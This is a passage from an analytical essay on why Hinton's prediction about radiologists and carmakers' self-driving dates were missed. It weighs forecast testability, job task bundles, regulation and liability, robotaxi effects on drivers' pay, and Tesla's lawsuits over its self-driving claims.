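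### Making "eventually" testable

A prediction that something will happen eventually can come true but can't be proved wrong, because its defender can always say it needs more time. Hinton's "in the end" has this problem. So does a remark by Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes on whether AI will wipe out radiology: "Maybe it will eventually, but not in the last five years."

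To be testable, the prediction needs an event that others can check and a date after which its defender will admit it was wrong. A commenter in the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* tried to supply both for the 2016 remark, writing that by November 2026 deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, apart from any legal requirement for a trained doctor. This version claims more about capability than Hinton did, but it can be tested, and it has failed.

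Hinton's latest prediction could take the same form. For example, it could say that by October 2046, software will issue the final report on at least 90% of CT scans, MRI scans and X-rays in the United States, with no doctor looking at the images. That deadline would give him three times his original limit of ten years. He might prefer different numbers, but if he won't name any, "wrong about the timing but not the direction" expresses faith in the technology and nobody can test it.

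The last date also has to stay fixed. Musk has given many dates for self-driving Teslas, and each was testable. But if a forecaster replaces every missed date with a new one, with the same confidence, the whole series is almost as hard to refute as a prediction that it will happen "eventually".

### What a missed date should teach

How much should people change their minds when a predicted event doesn't happen? The answer depends on what they believed before.

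Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a technology will never arrive and that it has a 10% chance of arriving each year until it does. Imagine 200 possible worlds, 100 of each kind. After eight years, the technology will be missing from all 100 of the "never" worlds and from about 43 of the others, because 0.9⁸ is about 0.43. It is still on its way in 43 of those 143 worlds, so the probability that it will ever arrive has fallen from 50% to about 30%, which is a substantial drop but far from a refutation.

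If a forecaster was 95% sure that the technology would arrive within five years, and the chance was the same every year, that yearly chance would be about 45%. By this forecast, the chance that the technology would still not have arrived is 5% after five years and about 0.8% after eight.

The same eight years therefore count about 50 times as heavily against the confident forecaster as against someone who expected a 10% chance each year. A missed date can show that a forecaster was too confident without showing that the event will never happen.

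The calculation assumes a constant yearly chance of success, which is unrealistic for a technology that is improving. Suppose the chance is only 1% a year for the first eight years and 20% a year after that. Someone who began by giving equal odds to this schedule and to "never" would still give the schedule a 48% chance after eight years without success, because success was unlikely in those years anyway. Hinton and Musk can't use this argument to defend their original forecasts, because they put most of the probability in the early years. A new forecaster can use it, but only by saying in advance when the likely years begin.

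Robotaxis have spread to many cities, and software has matched or beaten radiologists in several tests of image interpretation. This progress would be surprising if the technology were never going to arrive. It should therefore raise the probability of eventual success, perhaps by more than the missed dates lowered it, though it doesn't justify the original confidence about the dates.

### How long the delay is and who could have foreseen it

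Overconfidence and delay are compatible explanations for the missed predictions. Hinton may turn out to be right that software will interpret nearly all scans, but he would still have been far too sure that it would outperform radiologists by 2021. The two sides have more room to disagree about how long the delay will last and whether the forecasters could have foreseen it.

For radiology, they could have foreseen at least part of it. Hinton now blames his mistake partly on not knowing what radiologists do, which he could have learned in 2016 by asking some. Gans and his co-authors had found Hinton's prediction compelling, but when they looked into it for their book *Prediction Machines*, written after the Toronto conference, they concluded that people would keep several roles in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term. Stempniak reports that Matthew Callstrom, who chairs radiology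 at the Mayo Clinic, told the *New York Times* that he and his colleagues had not expected AI to replace radiologists because "We knew how hard it is". Callstrom was speaking with hindsight in 2025, but the clinic had spent the previous nine years hiring radiologists.

The length of the delay was harder to predict, especially for cars. Brooks was right in 2018 that the industry's dates were much too early, but Waymo's San Francisco service arrived about eight years before he thought such a service possible.

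## The case that the error was about jobs rather than machines

Hinton attributed his mistake partly to not knowing enough about what radiologists do and not expecting faster interpretation to increase the demand for scans. Economists combine these points to argue that the predictions failed because forecasters misunderstood the work people were doing, even though they judged the machines reasonably well.

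### A job as a bundle of tasks

In their 2018 book *Prediction Machines*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb describe AI as a cheap way to make predictions. They use the word broadly, to include working out from a scan whether a patient has a tumour. But a prediction is only one part of a decision, and most jobs involve many decisions. When predictions get cheaper, the skills people use alongside them can become more valuable, much as cheaper printers increase the demand for ink.

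Gans quotes the book's list of five roles that people would keep in medical imaging. People would choose which image to take, use live images during procedures, interpret the software's output, train it on new technology, and overrule it when they had information it lacked. Choosing images and carrying out procedures would remain even if software interpreted every image perfectly. The other three roles exist largely because software has limitations, so they could shrink as it improves.

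The work could also continue without radiologists doing it. The three economists left open whether radiologists would keep these roles, lose them to other specialists or merge with pathologists, who examine tissue samples. Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, worries that better AI will tempt hospitals to replace a doctor with a nurse, or a specialist radiologist with a primary care doctor, according to GRASP Lab's *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026).

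In 2025 Mousa used the idea that a job is a bundle of tasks to explain why American hospitals still wanted radiologists. She also pointed out that software often performs worse outside the hospital where its developers trained it, and that regulators and insurers have resisted letting it work alone. The first of these three reasons is the one Hinton could most easily have checked in 2016.

### How radiologists spend their time

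The usual evidence for this argument is a study of three Vancouver-area hospitals, described in *Radiologists spend only a third of their time reading images* (Yee, 2013). In autumn 2012, a trained observer followed 14 radiologists for about 154 hours and recorded what they did. The radiologists spent 36.4% of their time interpreting images and 12.7% deciding how technologists should carry out each scan. Another 43.8% went on activities such as supervising scans, performing image-guided procedures, teaching and consulting other doctors. The remaining 7.1% was personal time.

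The study was small, and its sample probably understates how much many radiologists read. All 14 radiologists worked on site during the day, where colleagues could easily ask them for help, and they averaged six interruptions an hour. As a reader of Mousa's article pointed out, many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (2025), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz averaged the Vancouver results with those from a study of one trainee specialist in brain imaging, and found that radiologists spend 66.7% of their time performing and interpreting studies. That figure includes procedures as well as reading, but it suggests that 36% is too low for much of the profession.

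The rest of the job isn't safe from automation either. Langlotz cites research in which software could choose the scanning instructions for 69% of studies with 95% accuracy. A task can seem to need a person only because nobody has tried hard to automate it yet.

### Faster reading and more scans

Radiology had already been through one big increase in productivity. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images, which doctors could call up on a screen without waiting for someone to find and deliver a physical copy. At Vancouver General Hospital, Mousa reports, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT within a year. Each CT scan now took about half as much of a radiologist's time, but the hospital did not lay off any radiologists.

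Doctors also ordered more scans. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of imaging examinations per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%. Doctor visits did not increase nearly as much, so doctors were ordering more imaging per visit. Mousa attributes this to shorter waits for results. After digital systems were introduced, the median time for an X-ray report fell from 76 to 38 hours for patients sent home from emergency departments, and from 84 to 35 hours for those admitted to hospital. Scans are useful in more cases when the results arrive sooner, and whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became common.

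Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. It happens only when demand is elastic enough that a fall in price leads to a more than proportionate rise in use. The history of digital imaging is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because scanners also got faster and better over the same years.

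Other hospitals had less dramatic results. AuntMinnie's *PACS boosts productivity, reporting times* describes one that installed a digital system in 2003. Between 2002 and 2006, its monthly examinations rose by 30% and its number of radiologists rose by 15%. Each radiologist was therefore handling about 13% more examinations, but the hospital still needed more radiologists. Health Imaging's *PACS deployment powers productivity improvement* reports that researchers who studied New York University's hospital found no effect of the digital system on productivity.

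The comparison with AI has a more serious weakness. Digital imaging delivered scans faster, but a radiologist still had to read each one, so more scans always meant more reading. If software can report some scans alone, the number of scans can grow without giving people more to read.

### How many radiologists hospitals would need

AI's effect on the number of radiologists needed depends on the share of their time they spend reading scans. Let *r* be that share, *s* the fraction of reading time that AI saves, and *g* the new number of scans divided by the old. The number of radiologists needed is then (1 − *rs*) × *g* times the old number.

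If AI halved reading time for radiologists like those in Vancouver, who spend 36% of their time reading scans, the work per scan would fall to 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82 of its former level. If the number of scans then rose by 25%, as American caseloads did between 2018 and early 2025, a hospital would need 0.82 × 1.25 = 1.025 times as many radiologists as before. It would have to hire even though reading each scan, the task Hinton was thinking of, took half as long.

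| Radiologist's work | Effect of AI | Work per scan | Staff needed with 25% more scans | Growth in scans that would keep staffing level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% reading | Halves reading time | 0.82 | 1.025 | 22% |
| 36% reading | Does all the reading | 0.64 | 0.80 | 56% |
| 90% reading, such as a remote radiologist | Halves reading time | 0.55 | 0.69 | 82% |
| 90% reading, such as a remote radiologist | Does all the reading | 0.10 | 0.13 | 900% |

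Even if AI did all the reading, a hospital like those in Vancouver would still need 80% as many radiologists as before, which is a large cut but far from the end of the profession. For remote radiologists, just halving the reading time would eliminate nearly a third of the jobs. The argument about bundles of tasks therefore applies much better to some radiologists than to others. Hinton based his picture of the job on a former student who only interpreted scans, and it was accurate for part of the profession.

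The calculation assumes that all of a radiologist's work grows in proportion to the number of scans. That is reasonable for supervising scans and discussing results, but not for work such as staff meetings. If only the reading grew, the first row's staffing figure would be 0.64 + (0.18 × 1.25) = 0.865 instead of 1.025. The true figure is probably between the two, so the hospital might need slightly fewer radiologists rather than slightly more.

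The result also changes if AI helps with other tasks. Langlotz assumes that software could cut the time spent choosing scanning instructions by 60%. In the Vancouver hospitals, that would save another 7.6% of radiologists' time and reduce the first row's staffing figure to 0.93. But halving reading time is more than AI has usually achieved. In the test of Alibaba's abdominal CT model, radiologists saved 30.7% of their time per scan, which would put the figure at 1.11.

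Langlotz made a much more detailed version of this calculation. He listed the ways AI could affect each of a radiologist's tasks and estimated the size of each effect over five years. His model predicts that AI will reduce the hours radiologists need to work by 33%, with a range from 14% to 49%. Most of the reduction comes from software that drafts reports and from letting software handle some X-rays and mammograms without a radiologist. When he assumed that image interpretation takes up 80% of radiologists' time, the reduction rose only to 35%.

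Langlotz concludes that job losses are unlikely because growth in imaging will probably more than offset the saving in radiologists' time. His own figures make this less certain. With a 33% saving, scans would have to increase by 49% to keep staffing level. He notes that cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, have nearly doubled over the past decade, but even a full doubling in ten years is growth of only about 41% every five years. At that rate, hospitals would need about 5% fewer radiologist hours than today. His conclusion is still plausible, because radiologists are in short supply and, as he points out, it is unlikely that every hospital will adopt every tool. But it depends on incomplete adoption as well as rising demand, and he based many of his estimates on his own judgement because nobody has measured the effects.

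### Clearance, payment and liability

Letting software handle scans alone is also the change that American rules make hardest. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, treats imaging software as either assistive or autonomous. With assistive software, a licensed doctor must read the scan and sign the report, and the maker need only show that the software performs as well as products already on sale. Autonomous software doesn't require a doctor to look at the scan, but Mousa describes a much higher standard for it. The maker must show that the software will reject any scan it can't handle, such as one that is blurry or comes from an unusual scanner, because a hidden defect could otherwise harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

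GRASP Lab reports that 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices the FDA has authorised are for radiology, so the FDA has not kept AI out of the field. But a company that retrains its software must get approval again, so the products hospitals can buy tend to lag behind the best available models.

A few programs do have permission to read images without a doctor, but only for narrow tasks. In the United States, IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. It may examine only adults with no previous diagnosis of the condition, it needs two images of a specified quality, and it must refer the patient to an eye specialist if the images are poor. In Europe, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained certification in 2022 for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays that it classifies as normal and leaves the others to radiologists.

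Payment rules matter too. In 2001 Medicare, the American public insurance programme mainly for older people, began paying radiologists $7 more for a screening mammogram if they used an early kind of detection software. By 2010, radiologists were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. The software proved disappointing, and Medicare ended the bonus in 2018. Hospitals and doctors will evidently adopt software quickly when paid to, but this payment rewarded radiologists for using the software themselves. Mousa writes that a hospital that wanted software to read images without a radiologist would have to seek exceptions to the usual billing rules.

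The hospital would also have to find insurance. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that one faulty program could injure many patients at once. Mousa quotes standard contract language that limits cover to interpretations "reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician". One insurer, Berkley, sells policies with an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The maker of IDx-DR avoided this problem by promising to compensate clinics for harm caused by its software's mistakes, provided the clinics follow the FDA's conditions. Other companies could make the same promise if they trusted their products enough.

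### Whether the law or the work protects radiologists

These rules suggest a rival explanation, that hospitals may employ radiologists because they need a doctor's signature, while the rest of their work matters much less. The reader who raised remote work in response to Mousa's article made this argument and added that people without such legal protection, such as software developers, should expect AI to affect them differently.

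Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Their job looked unusually easy to automate, so he takes their survival as good evidence that AI will not displace workers in general. But if radiologists survived because the law protects them, their survival is much weaker evidence that other workers are safe.

In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs the 11 hospitals of NYC Health + Hospitals, America's largest public hospital system, supported the legal explanation. He said that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were ready to take on the regulations, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. He proposed having AI read images first, with radiologists looking only at those it flagged as abnormal. He asked other hospital chiefs why they shouldn't press New York State to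 allow this, and Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital with tight margins, called the idea "a game-changer".

David Lubarsky, who runs the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said his network's AI was better than people at reading mammograms. For women not at high risk, he said, a negative result was wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. That rate is hard to reconcile with the Swedish breast-screening trial, in which about 15 in 10,000 women in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings, even though a radiologist had also read every mammogram. Lubarsky's patients may have had a lower risk, or his network may count only the mistakes it found sooner. Regulators should not rely on his figure until someone has followed those women for a year or two.

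Radiologists responded angrily. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, told Radiology Business that reading by AI alone would "immediately result in patient harm and death". Doctors Council (2026), the union for doctors in Katz's hospitals, said it welcomed technology that strengthened doctors' expertise but not technology that replaced it.

Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, which Katz used to run, questioned the savings. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that he put the system's annual budget at $9.2 billion, radiologists' labour at less than 1% of that, and the projected deficit at $1.2 billion within four years. Dismissing every radiologist would save less than $92 million a year, or under 8% of that deficit. As Brunner said, that would not fix the system's finances, but few hospital managers would ignore a saving of that size. Brunner also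 doubted that the technology was ready, and expected lawyers, legislators and lobbyists to resist any change in the rules.

Rishi Seth, a radiologist who works for the software company Rad AI, makes a better argument in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. He writes that companies that sell imaging software usually disclaim responsibility for the diagnosis, so removing the radiologist leaves it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. He also thinks autonomous interpretation will very likely become viable eventually. Everyone in this dispute has an interest in the outcome. Katz has a budget to balance, radiologists have jobs to protect, and Seth's employer sells software for radiologists to use.

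The law can't fully explain why radiologists weren't replaced over the past decade. It required a doctor's signature but didn't specify how long the doctor had to spend on the images. If software had been doing nearly all the work, each radiologist could have signed many more reports and hospitals could have hired fewer radiologists. Instead, hospitals competed for them. Liability does make quick signatures risky, because a doctor who signs without checking will take the blame for errors, but for most of the decade the simpler obstacle was that software couldn't interpret the usual range of images.

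Katz's case is strongest for screening mammograms. In Sweden, AI could take over one radiologist's reading for most women because two radiologists had been reading every mammogram. American programmes normally use only one, so removing one reading there would leave many mammograms with no radiologist at all. Langlotz cites studies in which AI could identify up to half of screening mammograms, and up to 40% of outpatient X-rays, as almost certainly normal. If those results held up in ordinary use, the rules would be preventing a real saving.

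Gans describes the insurers' concern as a response to a real risk rather than a form of regulation, so changing the rules would not remove it. But the legal explanation matters more as the software improves. In 2021, a hospital that was free to dismiss its radiologists would have had nothing to replace them with. By 2026, it could have used software for some of their reading, and the law was one of the main things stopping it.

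### Drivers in cities with robotaxis

Misunderstanding jobs explains much less about the missed predictions for cars. Ford, BMW and Tesla missed their dates because they had not built cars that could drive themselves, and a better understanding of taxi drivers' jobs would not have helped. But the same reasoning suggests that drivers' jobs will be at risk once the cars work. Driving is most of a ride-hailing driver's job, so the driver is more like a remote radiologist than one in a Vancouver hospital. A robotaxi also needs nobody in the driver's seat to supervise it. If cheaper rides attract more passengers, driverless cars can carry them too.

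Drivers do have tasks besides driving. Leah Kaplan, a researcher at George Washington University, says in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) that people amazed by a driverless car easily forget "all the other pieces that the driver was providing". Some of this work turns into different jobs. Landymore's *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (2026) reports that former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars.

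Robotaxis now have a large enough market share for an effect on drivers to be visible. *Waymo забрала до 19% рынка такси в крупных городах США* (Darth Sahara, 2026) cites an estimate by the data company YipitData that robotaxis account for 15% of booking value in San Francisco and Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix. At a 15% robotaxi share, the total market would have to be about 18% bigger than before for human drivers to have as much business as they used to.

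Most of the evidence on drivers' pay comes from one company, Gridwise, which tracks the earnings of people who drive for services such as Uber and Lyft. Gridwise Analytics (2026) reported that in its data for 2024 and 2025, drivers in five cities with robotaxis completed 5.3% fewer trips per hour than a year earlier, compared with a 2.6% fall nationwide. The fall was nearly 10% in Los Angeles. Hourly pay rose by about 2% nationwide but fell in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

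Newer figures are more mixed. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* compares the second quarter of 2026 with the same quarter of 2024. In San Francisco, the typical passenger still paid $16.95, but the ride-hailing company's fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 per trip, and drivers earned 16% more per quarter. Across the five cities, average bonuses rose from $0.50 to $1.43 per trip while other incentive payments fell from $0.41 to $0.18, so drivers gained about $0.70 per trip from the two combined. Elsewhere in the country, the companies' fees rose. Uber and Lyft may be giving up some of their income to keep drivers while they compete with Waymo.

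Robotaxis could still be harming drivers even if average quarterly income has risen, because drivers may be working longer hours and the average leaves out people who have given up driving. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) reports from Gridwise's data that Los Angeles drivers have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived. The companies' fees as a share of the price fell by only 3.3% there, compared with 46% in San Francisco. In Atlanta that share fell by 29%, yet *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a drivers' union blames Waymo for lower pay.

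Gridwise acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other differences between cities. The fall in trips per hour is consistent with robotaxis taking passengers, but with only five cities, local changes in tourism or the number of drivers could account for much of it. So far, robotaxis appear to have reduced work for some drivers rather than eliminated the occupation. S&P Global, whose forecast Gridwise cites, does not expect robotaxis to overtake human ride-hailing in the United States until about 2041.

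The expectation of driverless trucks may affect drivers before the trucks do. In *End of the Road?* (2025), the economist Danial Salman found that truck-driving employment and the number of people getting commercial licences fell more in parts of the United States with greater exposure to autonomous vehicles. Salman also found that the drivers who remained worked longer hours and were less likely to take out mortgages. Few driverless trucks were carrying freight at the time, so fear of job loss probably explains much of the change. A prediction that machines will replace an occupation can therefore shrink it while employers still need the workers, which is the effect Reincke fears in radiology.

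## The case that company promises were promotion rather than forecasts

The explanations so far assume that people believed the dates they gave. But companies also had other reasons to announce early dates for driverless cars. A date could help them sell cars, raise money or give their engineers a target. Dates announced for those reasons are poor evidence of what experts expected.

### What an early date is worth to a company

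Tesla began selling its Full Self-Driving package in 2016, so buyers were paying for features it had not finished. In May 2019, it raised more than $2 billion from investors, about two weeks after Musk predicted a million robotaxis by the end of 2020. Musk had a reason to sound optimistic so soon before the fundraising, though the timing doesn't prove that he made the prediction to raise money.

Some dates were also targets. Musk called the drive from Los Angeles to New York "our goal", and Urmson's remark about his son's driving licence was partly a statement of intent. A manager may reasonably set targets that the team has only a 30% chance of meeting, to make people work faster, and would then expect to miss about seven in ten. This defence does not cover dates that Musk presented as certain, such as "next year for sure".

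Listeners learn little from an announcement that a company would have made whether or not it was on track. Suppose a listener thinks a carmaker has a 20% chance of producing a driverless car within three years. If the carmaker would announce the car 90% of the time when it was on track and 10% of the time when it wasn't, hearing the announcement should raise the listener's estimate to 69%. If the second figure were 80% instead of 10%, the estimate should rise only to 22%.

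### The investors' lawsuit

In February 2023 investors sued Tesla and Musk for fraud in *Lamontagne v. Tesla*. They claimed that Musk had misled them from 2019 to 2023 about the safety, capability and progress of Tesla's self-driving technology. A federal judge in California, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, dismissed the case in September 2024.

The dismissal became famous for the word "puffery", a legal term for praise or optimism so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. The law firm Goodwin's *Northern District of California Partially Dismisses Investor Suit Against Meta* (2025), which also covers the Tesla case, gives "absurdly safe" and "superhuman" as examples from the ruling. The judge also applied the label to a few statements about dates, including one that the technology would be available "aspirationally by the end of the year", quoted in Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates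 winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense*. She did not apply it to claims that people could check, such as one about injury statistics.

The judge did not treat all of Musk's dates as puffery. Their main protection was the safe harbor, a rule that covers statements about the future. A company is not liable for a failed forecast if it gave meaningful warnings at the time, or if investors can't show that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The rule lets honest companies discuss their plans, but it also means a company takes little legal risk by announcing an early date.

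The judge allowed the investors to amend their complaint, but they appealed instead. In December 2025, three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc*, without relying on the argument that the statements were puffery. They held that at least four of the eight disputed statements about dates were clearly opinions, and that the investors had not offered facts showing that Musk didn't honestly believe them.

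The investors also pointed to Musk's sales of Tesla shares, which brought him about $39.4 billion during the period, according to Insurance Journal (2024). They argued that he needed a high share price to buy Twitter, according to Eslinger's *Musk Lied About Tesla To Fund Twitter Buy, 9th Circ. Told* (2025). The judges thought that his need for cash to buy Twitter was an innocent explanation for the sales, and noted that he had sold after the bad news about the technology came out. *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in January that they had refused to rehear the case. In April, Tesla asked a court to dismiss a similar suit by other investors, according to Ruscoe's *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals* (2026).

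Neither ruling established that Musk believed his dates. American law requires investors to present specific facts pointing to fraud before they can demand a company's internal documents. These investors did not meet that requirement, so the courts did not see whether Tesla's own schedules matched what Musk told the public.

### What Tesla told California's regulator

In January 2021 Musk told investors that he was "highly confident" a Tesla would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. On 9 March, officials at California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked CJ Moore, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, about Musk's claims. "Elon's tweet does not match engineering reality per CJ," one official wrote afterwards in a memo, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021). The memo classed Tesla's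 system as Level 2, which is driver assistance. Tesla also told the DMV that it might not achieve full self-driving by the end of the year, according to Claims Journal (2021).

The memo is good evidence that Musk's date was not his engineers' forecast, but much weaker evidence that he was lying. Tesla told the DMV that he was "extrapolating on the rates of improvement", as a sincere but overconfident forecaster might. The appeal judges also noted that Tesla never told the DMV his date was impossible.

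Tesla had reason to sound modest to the DMV, because a carmaker needs a permit to deploy anything above Level 2 in California. Its earlier letters about the test version of Full Self-Driving show how easily people can read too much into such statements. In *'Elon's Tweet Does Not Match Engineering Reality'*, Jalopnik took the letters as confirmation that the test version would never be full self-driving, whereas Electrek thought Tesla's cautious wording had confused reporters. The appeal judges pointed out that Tesla's statements to the DMV concerned only one feature, for driving on city streets.

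### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

In 2022, the California DMV accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". It also objected to Tesla's marketing of trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". At a hearing in July 2025, Tesla's lawyer said the company had "clearly and consistently" told customers to supervise the car, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). Tesla also argued that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016, respectively.

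The administrative judge, Juliet Cox, sided with the DMV, finding that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (Electrek, 2026). She proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The DMV adopted her findings but put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and avoided any suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

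Tesla changed the name in Europe as part of a bargain. Lambert reports that Tesla offered the name "Tesla Assisted Driving" during talks with Germany's transport minister in September 2026, and that Germany is now backing Tesla's application for approval across the European Union. Apart from the name, Tesla's German page is largely a translation of the American one, and its last section is still titled "The future is autonomous".

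Cox's finding that the ambiguity was intentional is the strongest official support for the view that Tesla's claims were promotion. But it concerns what Tesla implied its cars could already do, and a company can exaggerate its current product while sincerely believing its forecasts.

### Buyers who paid in advance

Thomas LoSavio paid $8,000 in early 2017 for two Tesla software packages, including $3,000 for Full Self-Driving. He says he relied on Tesla's statement that its new cars had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving, and on Musk's prediction that a Tesla would soon cross the country by itself. In August 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California allowed him to sue on behalf of thousands of other Californian buyers (*In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, 2025).

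Lin's order covered only the hardware statement, which was on Tesla's website from October 2016 to August 2024. She found too little evidence that most buyers had seen the prediction of a cross-country trip. Musk had made it only four times, and one of his tweets about it drew about 300 responses. This counts against the simplest version of the promotion argument, that the dates themselves sold the software. The hardware claim was probably more important to the sales pitch, although a few customers testified that they had taken even that as puffery.

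Musk has since conceded to investors that the older Hardware 3 computers are inadequate and that Tesla would have to replace them for customers who had bought Full Self-Driving (FSD). He said this would be "painful and difficult" and that he was "kind of glad that not that many people bought the FSD package".

Tesla argued in its defence that its website made self-driving conditional on "validation and regulatory approval". But the buyers presented evidence that Tesla had never applied to deploy a car at Level 3 or above in California. If so, slow regulators can hardly explain the delay.

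On 16 October 2026 an appeals court threw out Lin's order because the buyers couldn't show that all of them had seen the hardware statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court did not decide whether the statement was false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have asked a larger panel of judges to restore the group case. Without a group case, few people would find it worthwhile to sue Tesla over several thousand dollars.

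Tesla also faces lawsuits abroad. A Beijing court has held a first hearing in a suit over Full Self-Driving, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faceing China Lawsuit Over FSD Feature* (2026). In Australia, a class action that also covers unexpected braking and battery range had reached the document exchange stage by mid-2026, Levine writes in *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update* (2025).

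### Evidence that executives believed their dates

Musk has often admitted that his dates are unreliable. In July 2023 he said he had been wrong in the past and might be wrong again, and in October 2024 he said, "I tend to be a little optimistic with time frames". A sincere optimist might make these remarks, but so might a promoter, who loses little by admitting to past optimism if the next date sounds just as certain.

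Tesla's written warnings were more cautious than Musk's statements. The company said full autonomy depended on regulatory approval and on reliability "far in excess of human drivers", demonstrated over billions of miles. The appeal judges counted Tesla's warnings to investors as evidence against fraud. The warnings are weaker evidence of what Musk believed, because the safe harbor gives any company a reason to publish them, whether or not it believes the dates it predicts.

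Carmakers could have invested heavily in driverless cars without believing the dates they announced. Ford put $1 billion into Argo AI, and GM spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, before the two ventures closed. Companies would not spend that much for publicity alone, so their executives must have thought that driverless cars had a real chance of paying off. But an executive who saw only a 10% chance of success could justify spending $1 billion if success would be worth more than $10 billion, even if it came years late.

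### Hinton's interests in 2016

Hinton had some commercial interest in AI's reputation. Google, his part-time employer, had bought his start-up in 2013 and was developing software to interpret medical images. He made his prediction at a Toronto conference run by a programme for start-ups. He also became chief scientific adviser to the Vector Institute, an AI research centre that opened in Toronto in 2017 with money from governments and companies.

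But he had no radiology product to sell, and it is hard to see how he would have gained from saying five years instead of fifteen. He also repeated the prediction at a hospital, which someone trying to sell software to hospitals would have had good reason to avoid. Promotion is therefore a poor explanation for his mistake.

### How to tell promotion from belief

If a prediction was promotion, its failure shows that the source is unreliable, but not that AI researchers are badly calibrated, because calibration is about what people believe. Most of the missed predictions about cars came from people with something to sell. Without those predictions, the two cases provide little evidence that researchers are overconfident beyond Hinton's single forecast.

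A fair test of whether a prediction was promotion has to use evidence of what the speaker believed at the time, not just the fact that the prediction failed. Brin had as much reason to promote Google's cars as Ford had to promote its own, and his prediction did come true, though three years late.

Internal schedules would be the most useful evidence of whether a company believed its date, because a company that does will order parts, hire staff and apply for permits in time to meet it. In October 2024 Musk said he expected unsupervised driving in Texas and California in 2025. Tesla prepared its Austin service, but according to the evidence in Lin's August 2025 order, it had not applied for the approval it needed in California. This makes his prediction for California hard to take seriously.

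Engineers' private forecasts would also help distinguish overconfidence from promotion. A company was probably overconfident if those forecasts matched its public dates, and probably promoting itself if they were much later. The DMV memo suggests that Musk's 2021 date was promotion, but he may have disagreed with his engineers and believed his own extrapolation. The most likely explanation for his record is that he was optimistic by temperament and had strong commercial reasons not to correct that optimism.

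A bet would test the speaker's belief more directly. Someone who is 99% sure, as Musk now says he is about 2027, should be happy to risk $50 to win $1. It is hard to tell whether Musk's share sales were a bet against his own predictions, because he needed cash to buy Twitter. Refunds would be a clearer test, because a company that expects to deliver self-driving by a certain date can promise buyers their money back if it doesn't, and expect to pay out very little.

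## Why good test results took so long to become dependable services

Much of the delay for both driverless cars and radiology software came about because a system can perform well on common cases years before it is safe on rare ones. A company's motives can explain why it announced an early date, but not why the work then took so long.

Demonstrations reveal very little about rare cases. Suppose a driverless car makes a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles on average. It will complete about 99 out of 100 ten-mile demonstration trips without one, and its passengers will think the technology is ready. But over the 13,500 miles a typical American drives in a year, it would make 13 or 14 serious mistakes.

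Rare cases are also hard to eliminate because there are so many kinds. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, and a car meets each kind once every 10 million miles. The car will meet an unusual situation every 10,000 miles, but solving one kind removes only a thousandth of these encounters. Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015. On these assumptions, they would have met only about 12% of the kinds.

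### How many miles it takes to prove a car is safe

In April 2016, Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how many miles of driving it would take to prove driverless cars safe. They started from the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

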